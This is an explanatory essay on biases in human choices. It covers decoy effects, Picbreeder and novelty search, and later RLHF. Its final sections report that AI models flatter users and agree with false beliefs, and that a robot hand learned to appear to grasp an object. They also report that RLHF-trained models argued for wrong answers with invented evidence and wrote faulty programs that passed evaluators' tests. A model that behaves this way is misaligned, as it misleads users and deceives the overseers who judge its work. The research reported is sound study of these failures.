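Most of the evidence for the decoy effect came from products described by numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, many of them with pictures, drinks, sweets and other things that people could see or taste. The studies found significant decoy effects in four of five tests that used only numbers, but in none of 27 tests where people could experience at least one of the qualities directly.

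Some of these tests changed only how the same choice was presented. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When people saw the chances as percentages, the decoy raised the share who chose the riskier bet from 14% to 28%. When they saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

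A bad candidate sometimes seemed to hurt the one it resembled. Offering watered-down grape drink reduced the share of people choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In another set of experiments, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) found only 11 reliable decoy effects in 91 attempts. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effects much smaller.

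But decoys can work when candidates are shown as pictures. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, argue that the effect depends on whether people can see that one candidate has more of something than another. In their first experiment, people chose between a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a decoy, a large bottle that was only partly full, raised the share of people choosing the full large bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%.

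The effect reversed when the options differed in colour, typeface or shape:

| Options | Flaw in the decoy | Share of the similar option without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarves | less attractive pattern | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Logos | uneven letter spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow signs | distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% |

The scarf result is the least convincing because the researchers excluded about half the participants, mostly for preferring the supposed decoy or having no preference. The other two experiments didn't have this problem, and almost nobody in them chose the decoy. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people see the flawed logo and its good counterpart as two examples of the same kind, so the flaw counts against both.

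This matters for interactive evolution, which often shows a good image beside flawed copies of it. If the experiments are a guide, a well-proportioned sofa could lose support because similar sofas beside it have crooked legs, and the program would then select against all of them. However, people in these experiments chose once from two or three options, and the effect may be different for someone who sees 20 pictures and can pick several.

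Decoys may also have less influence when there are more options. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. The researchers looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, in shops where the other wines on sale varied. A wine did better when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, but the change in preference was only about 1%. The researchers inferred which wines were on sale from other customers' purchases that day, so they may have missed some.

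### Where a candidate appears

Position can affect choices even when the candidates are identical, as in the stockings experiment. It can also change the effect of a decoy. In one experiment by Brendl and colleagues, people chose among pictures of pool tables for a game of chance, and the decoy effect was significant only when the smaller of the two main tables was on the left. This was their only experiment in which the arrangement made a significant difference. They also describe earlier work in which people had to pick the largest of several shapes, and changing the arrangement reversed the decoy effect.

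Shuffling the candidates turns a preference for one side into random noise, which an evolutionary search can tolerate fairly well. Shuffling isn't possible if position has a meaning, as when a program displays candidates in order of predicted score. If people then favour the first few they see, the predictions will appear more accurate than they are.

Shuffling the candidates doesn't remove a decoy's influence, because the same candidates are still on the screen. To do that, a program would have to show a promising candidate again alongside different ones, which would use up some of the few choices a person is willing to make.

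## Why choosing the closest match can lead away from the goal

Someone with a particular result in mind tends to pick whichever candidate looks most like it. Dawkins did this when he tried to breed his lost insects again, and several times the search led away from them. Researchers in evolutionary computation use the term *deception* for cases where candidates that score better lead away from the goal. The score may measure closeness to the goal accurately and still be a bad guide to which candidate to breed from.

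Suppose a robot in a maze has a goal just behind a wall, and the only way round starts in the opposite direction. One robot drives straight at the wall and stops a metre from the goal. Another takes the correct turning but runs out of time 20 metres away. If we choose the closer robot as the parent, its offspring will also drive at the wall. The other robot would have been a *stepping stone*, an intermediate candidate from which a later success descends. Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, point out that a stepping stone needn't be the best solution at the time.

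Choosing the closest match works well if the intermediate candidates that lead to the goal resemble it. Much of the evidence about whether they do comes from Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures together.

### How Picbreeder worked

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the website of the same name, which opened in 2008. A user saw 15 images and picked from one to 14 of them as parents for the next 15. When satisfied, the user published an image, and anyone else could *branch* from it by breeding a new line of images from a copy, which left the original unchanged.

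A small neural network draws each image. It takes each pixel's horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance $d$ from the centre, and returns a brightness and a colour. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A bell curve such as $e^{-x^2}$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it makes the left and right sides of a picture match. A sine wave produces repeated stripes. Later nodes combine these patterns into more complicated ones.

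The first networks are tiny. Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, changes the weights at random and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so the pictures can become more complex over generations.

Branching let users get further before they tired. In one example, a user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from scratch. Breeding a different landscape from an existing one took 14, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

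It also meant people with different tastes didn't have to agree. In an earlier project, Living Image, visitors voted on a single shared set of pictures and completed 25 generations in 14 months, with 8,346 votes. By 2011, Picbreeder's users had published more than 7,000 images from over 140,000 generations. But most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything, and Secretan and colleagues accept that the method could not match an expert designer.

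### What its users rewarded

Almost all randomly generated networks produce blobs and smears, yet Picbreeder's users found butterflies, penguins, teapots and planets. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley explains how he found a car. He had branched from an alien face that someone else had bred, hoping to get more of them. Then the eyes moved down the picture and started to look like wheels. He says he would never have picked the alien if he had been looking for a car.

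The site's best-known picture, the Skull, took 74 generations. Its ancestors include images that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Nothing about these images suggests a skull, so Woolley and Stanley (2011) conclude in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that users chose them because they found them appealing.

Woolley and Stanley also report that people who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly generally failed and found the site frustrating, while beginners with no particular aim often had an appealing image within 10 to 30 generations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the people with a target needed a particular image to succeed.

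### Making the Skull the target

Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when a program selects images for their similarity to a target. They took six images that users had bred and tried to breed each one again with the same software and the same kind of network, but with a similarity score in place of the user's choices. The program could also evaluate far more images than a person could, with 150 in each generation and up to 30,000 generations in each run.

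To calculate the score, the program turned each image into a list of $n$ numbers: the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If $c_i$ is a number from the candidate and $t_i$ is the corresponding number from the target, the fitness is

$$f = 1 - \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - e^{-5|c_i - t_i|}\right)\right]^2.$$

A perfect copy scores 1. A run counted as successful if it produced an image scoring above 0.75, which the researchers judged a reasonable likeness. They made 20 attempts at each target.

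| Target | Successful runs | Average generations in those runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the new networks | Connections in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The 20 attempts at the Skull covered 90 million images, and none came close to matching it. The original's line of descent covers 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 images.

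Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to deception, meaning that the images that lead to a target may not resemble it. When a user bred the Eye, the images looked nothing like an eye for roughly the first seven generations, so a program that scores images by their likeness to the Eye would have discarded them. In the one run that succeeded, the intermediate images did look like the target, and the program improved them a patch at a time. They think this patchwork process explains why the run took thousands of generations and produced a larger network than the original.

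They therefore argue that a more accurate measure of similarity wouldn't help, because the early ancestors of the Eye really are unlike it and would get even lower scores.

### Other reasons for the failures

The comparison between 74 generations and 30,000 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after users had found them. If users had bred a memorable lobster instead of the Skull, the lobster might have been the target. The 74 generations cover only the line that led to the Skull. Across the whole site, users saw about 2 million images over 140,000 generations, and the Skull appeared once.

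Woolley and Stanley accept that the Skull appeared only once and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed again from scratch. They argue that Picbreeder should get credit for its steady supply of interesting images, not for any particular one. That is a good argument for searching without a target when many different results would do, but it doesn't show that someone who needs a skull should search that way.

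Deception also can't explain all the failures. The image called Simple comes from the first generation, so it has no ancestors for the program to overlook, yet six of the 20 runs failed to match it. When the researchers supplied the correct network structure and let the program adjust only the five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. The measure of similarity was good enough for finding the weights, and the difficulty came from having to find the structure too.

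The sizes of the networks are further evidence of this. For each target, the researchers show the best networks from ten of the 20 runs. For the Skull, these have 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. For Simple, they have 20 to 27, at least four times as many as the original. The program seems to have produced networks of about the same size whatever the target was, too large for the easy images and possibly too small for the hard ones. The way the automated search added and removed connections may therefore be partly responsible.

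The formula also barely rewards the program for keeping a rough likeness. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a pixel that is wrong by 0.5 adds 0.92 to the total difference, and one that is wrong by 1 adds 0.99. Making a completely wrong pixel only half wrong therefore lowers the total by just 0.07.

### Better ways to reach a known target

In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney tried a measure of similarity closer to human judgement than pixel comparison. It compares the features that a trained image-recognition network detects in two pictures. The targets were a photograph of a sunrise and four Picbreeder images: a skull, a butterfly, an apple and a dolphin.

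When NEAT minimised the average pixel error, it got stuck on simple, blurry images. With the new measure, it usually found the right general shape but few details. Dean and Cheney then used gradient descent after every change to a network's structure. This standard method for training neural networks calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Dean and Cheney also gave the networks extra wave patterns as inputs, which made fine detail easier to draw.

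| Method (all with the new measure) | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.44 |
| NEAT, with about as much computation as the full method | 0.50 |
| NEAT with gradient descent | 0.62 |
| NEAT with gradient descent and wave patterns | 0.71 |

This is evidence against Woolley and Stanley's prediction that a better measure would make the search worse. It isn't conclusive, because Dean and Cheney compared the two measures mainly by looking at the pictures. Most of the numerical improvement came from gradient descent. The dolphin remained difficult for every version.

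Another solution is to keep images that don't yet resemble the target. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, did this with quality-diversity search, as did the floor-plan program described earlier. The search keeps a dish-like image if it is the best of its kind, even if another image matches the Skull better. It was far better at recreating images that users had bred than an ordinary search for the closest match.

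The program still had a target, so the target isn't necessarily the problem. The ordinary search fails because it discards everything that currently looks worse. But *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that Gaier and colleagues compared their method only with a single-objective search. Few studies have compared quality-diversity search with methods that pursue several objectives at once, which might also preserve useful stepping stones without trying to collect different kinds of candidate.

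### Two networks that draw the same Skull

Gradient descent can even produce a copy of the Skull that looks identical to the original. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the network that users had evolved and rearranged it into regular layers without changing the picture. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the Skull pixel by pixel. The training failed when they used the original, irregular network.

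So a program can reach the Skull without passing through a dish, but it needs a copy of the Skull. Someone using interactive evolution usually can't supply a copy of the picture they want, because it doesn't exist yet.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the copy is worse in another way. Displaying each node's output as an image shows how a network builds its picture. In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early stage, and separate nodes handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and the intermediate images are a disorganised patchwork. The researchers call this a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network handles one feature in several disconnected places, and changing that feature disturbs unrelated ones.

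The difference shows when a single weight changes. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best, but also published the full set.

Someone who only wants a picture of a skull can use either the evolved network or the copy. The choice matters a great deal for further breeding, because mutations of the evolved network produce new skulls, while mutations of the copy produce damaged ones.

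Users may have rewarded well-organised networks without intending to. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) counted how many published images users had bred directly from each Picbreeder image. Images with better-organised networks tended to have more direct descendants. One likely reason is that people publish a new version only if it differs in some interesting way, and these networks produce more versions worth publishing. The count is a rough measure because images that spent a long time on the front page also attracted more users.

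It is less clear that the lack of a target produced the tidy networks. The evolved network grew from a simple one over many generations, while the copy had its full size from the start and learned by a different method. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general, and they think gradient descent might produce better-organised networks with a different objective. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised networks even with a target picture, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.

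### AI models in place of the users

Picbreeder closed in about 2016, so researchers can't easily change its rules and see what people do. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* recreated the site with vision-language models, which interpret both pictures and text, as its users. In each session, a model saw 100 published images and chose one to branch from, or started from scratch. It then picked parents for 20 generations, published an image and gave it a title. The instructions didn't specify what to breed. Each run produced about 2,000 images, and each version of the experiment had six runs.

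They tested several models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main experiments. Gemini 3 Pro did worse because it got stuck more often on perfecting particular images. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted towards fine, noisy patterns, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL produced only these patterns.

The researchers measured the collections in four ways. *Recall* is how closely the best-matching images resemble 1,824 everyday things. *Visual coverage* is how widely the images differ, and *semantic coverage* is how widely their captions differ. *Tree balance* is low when most images descend from a few favourites. Higher scores are better for the first three.

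| Who chose | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, with 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Gemini with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Gemini with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
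| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

Without any additions, Gemini produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but hardly more variety. It repeatedly chose similar images, and its collections contained dozens of minor variations on fox-like shapes and fishbones. When the researchers let it see its previous ten decisions, it often bred near-photographic pictures of the tops of drinks cans. In one such run, every image on the top-rated list was a can with the maximum score of 5.

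The researchers compared the ancestors of a car bred by people with those of a car bred by Gemini. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Gemini's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. Most of Gemini's steps were already related to cars, whereas the people made larger jumps. These are only two lines of descent, but they fit the general impression that the models were less likely to change direction.

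Randomising some of Gemini's selections increased variety. Too much randomness also made the images less recognisable, and recall fell to 0.084 when 75% of the selections were random.

The personalities worked better. Another model wrote up to 1,000 short descriptions of character traits, and the researchers added one at random to the instructions for each session. With ten personalities, each kept to its own part of the collection. One was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" and published many almost identical red rectangles. With 100, visual coverage rose well above that of the unmodified model, and recall was as high as for the human collection. The researchers suggest that with many personalities, each seldom finds its own earlier work among the 100 images offered, so it has to start from something it wouldn't have chosen.

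With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage was slightly higher than for people, but this is misleading because 10% to 20% of the images were dense, mostly grey patterns that meant nothing to the researchers. The captioning model described these patterns in very different ways, which raised the score. The researchers suspect that many personalities could each find something in the patterns that fit their criteria. Having many criteria helped as long as each one could still rule out a bad image.

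The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), also shows a skull that the models bred. Changing a single weight in its network still produces a skull, as in the human version, but the weights don't control separate features such as the mouth. That puts the network somewhere between the evolved and trained networks that Kumar and colleagues compared. This suggests that breeding without a fixed target helps to produce a well-organised network, although one skull is weak evidence.

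### Choosing what looks promising

If resemblance to the goal is a bad guide, a program can ignore the goal and look for anything new. *Novelty search* scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the program has already seen:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{distance}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour is usually the place where it stops. A robot that stops against the same wall as 15 others gets a low score, and one that stops in an empty corridor gets a high score, even if it is further from the goal. Once the program has filled the dead ends, it can score well only by going somewhere else.

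Novelty search can get lost when there are too many new things to try. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) therefore lets a person guide it. The person saw the paths of 12 robots and picked the promising ones. The person could then ask for ordinary offspring, run a novelty search from those picks, or let the program reduce the distance to the goal.

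Six people who knew about evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times. The table shows how many robots each method had to test on average.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the goal | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |
| Furthest along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Novelty search guided by a person | 6,729 | 7,481 |

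People needed about 30 decisions for each solution. Including thinking time, they solved the hard maze in under seven minutes on average, 3.5 times as fast as novelty search alone.

The people could see the whole maze and the robots couldn't, so Woolley and Stanley included the second method in the table, which rewarded robots for passing a series of points along the correct route. It still needed more than three times as many tests as the people did. They think people also noticed things the score left out, such as a robot making needless loops or doubling back. They leave open whether people would have equally good instincts about other problems.

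The people in this experiment had a clear goal. They did well because they judged which robot was worth developing, which for much of the search was not the same as judging which was closest to the goal. On the hard maze, they asked for a novelty search 59% of the time and for robots closer to the goal only 12% of the time. Woolley and Stanley intended the second option for the final stage, when nothing blocks the robot's path to the goal.

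### When vague or varied criteria help

Resemblance is a good guide when small improvements lead all the way to the goal. The coffee tasters could match a blend by repeatedly choosing the closest sample because a slightly better mixture of beans tastes slightly more like the target. The same is largely true of an image generator that draws only faces. A witness using one needs a particular face, so choosing whatever looks interesting would be a mistake.

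Vague criteria are more useful when nobody knows which steps lead to a good result and many different results would be welcome. A Picbreeder user who wasn't committed to alien faces could switch to a car when one appeared, while someone determined to get a better alien would have rejected the car.

A person with vague criteria may not get far alone. Picbreeder's users reached the Skull because the site kept the images earlier users had published, and people with other tastes could continue from them. A person working alone for 20 generations would probably have stopped at something like the dish. A program for a single user could help by saving discarded favourites and showing them again later, when the user may see something different in them.

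Choosing by varied criteria also gives different results from choosing at random. Random choice produced less recognisable images than Picbreeder's users did, and giving Gemini 100 personalities made its images more visually varied than adding random selections did. The users who picked the crescent and the dish were choosing the images they liked best, even though they weren't looking for a skull.

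None of these experiments assigned some people to pursue a target and others to follow their interest under the same conditions, then had independent judges compare the results. Picbreeder's users chose how to use the site, and the automated searches differed from them in other ways besides having a target. The maze experiment comes closest to practical advice for someone with a goal, which is to develop whatever looks promising while the route is unclear and to start choosing the closest match once the goal is within reach.

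## Training AI models on human choices

The people who guided robots through a maze could reject any that kept driving in circles, but in RLHF a reward model scores most answers without anyone reading them.

Slight tendencies in people's choices matter more when those choices are used to train a reward model. If people pick the longer of two answers a little more often, the reward model may add a small bonus for extra length, however long the answers already are.

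### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a surrogate model's score so high that true quality levels off or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Measuring the effect with real people would be expensive because they would have to judge many answers at every stage.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to choose between pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, then used reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* selection to find answers that a smaller model scored highly. With both methods, the smaller models' scores for these answers kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

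To describe the pattern, they measured how far the probabilities of different answers had moved from where they started. Let $d$ be the square root of this distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and let the gold score start at 0. The gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to 0 at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing.

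The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so vague or changing criteria didn't cause the decline. Random error in the smaller model's scores wouldn't explain it either. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, selecting for high scores raises quality only half as much as it raises the scores, but never lowers it. Quality probably fell because the smaller model makes bigger mistakes about answers unlike the ones it learned from, and the search finds the answers it overrates most.

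Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. But developers can't tell when to stop from the reward model's own score, because it is still rising at that point.

Developers can also train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the fall.

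### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias in people's choices can become a large one in a model's behaviour. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the ideal result of RLHF is a model that gives each answer with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

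where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is now the strength of the training.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and people choose the agreeing answer over a correction in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that 55% into a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If the answers don't differ in any other way that affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$. The model then agrees 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 41% at $\beta = 5$ and 65% at $\beta = 10$.

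The effect is much smaller if the original model rarely agrees. The same training at $\beta = 10$ raises agreement from 1% to only 7%. Correct answers may also earn more reward for other reasons, which can cancel or reverse the bias. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing.

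### Length, lists and jargon

Length is the best-known example of a slight preference that training exaggerates. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which an AI model applied the rule that longer answers are better. Its choices matched about 57% of people's choices in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. According to earlier research reviewed in the paper, RLHF greatly amplifies this preference.

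Longer answers can also contain more useful information. Two methods for removing the effect of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

Developers can look for such effects by comparing a reward model's scores with the features of the answers. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of conversations and people's choices between them. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted the equation

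$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \text{error},$$

where $f_k(t)$ is 1 if conversation $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ allows for differences between prompts. They call $\beta_k$ the *feature imprint*. It estimates how much a feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

Researchers compared a reward model trained on HH-RLHF with an earlier version not trained on it. The imprint of harmlessness, meaning how much the model rewarded it, rose from −0.85 to 2.09, where scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2. The model had therefore learned to reward harmlessness, as its developers intended. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but the model still rewarded it. When the researchers reworded some answers without changing their meaning, the model was slightly more likely to get a comparison wrong if the preferred answer had lost its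 positive tone.

The trained reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43% for the earlier version. Some of these disagreements may come from the human choices themselves. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Among the pairs where both versions of the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, GPT-4 Turbo's judgment matched the human choice only 34% of the time when it found a difference.

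Feature imprints can be misleading if a feature often occurs with something the labels leave out. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs of answers for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

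The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in about 40% of cases, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. On average, exaggerating a feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) but made the reward models more likely to favour it (+0.36). Lists were the main exception, where the choices differed in only about 15% of cases.

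In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it without liking the jargon, if jargon appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons, just as round shapes can spread because some of the best blue candidates happen to be round. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, but this reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

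### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people's choices favored sycophantic answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict which answer people had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

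Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning on such choices, some kinds of sycophancy increased, but using the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers reduced other kinds.

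A small preference for agreement also appears in more recent measurements, and it depends heavily on who is choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement. The answers came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the dataset of deliberately varied answers described earlier.

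| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. For these claims, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the less agreeable one. These figures weaken the idea that people simply like flattery. But the researchers didn't train models on the three datasets, and Shapira and colleagues' calculation shows why even a small preference could matter.

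Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so current training methods don't inevitably make models sycophantic.

Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were invented and the messages deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often the models agree inappropriately in ordinary conversations.

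### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click after an answer. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed.

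Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response and launched the update.

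The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the metrics are good.

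The testers had noticed a real fault but couldn't name it. OpenAI overruled them because the measurements were clearer, although the testers' vague impression was the better guide in this case. The users' positive reactions were probably sincere too, but a thumbs-up records only how someone feels about one answer just after reading it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

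### Looking right to the evaluator

Sometimes people know exactly what they want but can't see whether they are getting it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from video clips, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, which let people apply the criterion they already had.

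Written answers can have the same problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check work a model produced before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run their own tests.

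The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

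| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the answer | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct answers barely changed, but the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

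*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) identifies a serious problem with the question-answering experiment. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which didn't contain enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases, so it could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

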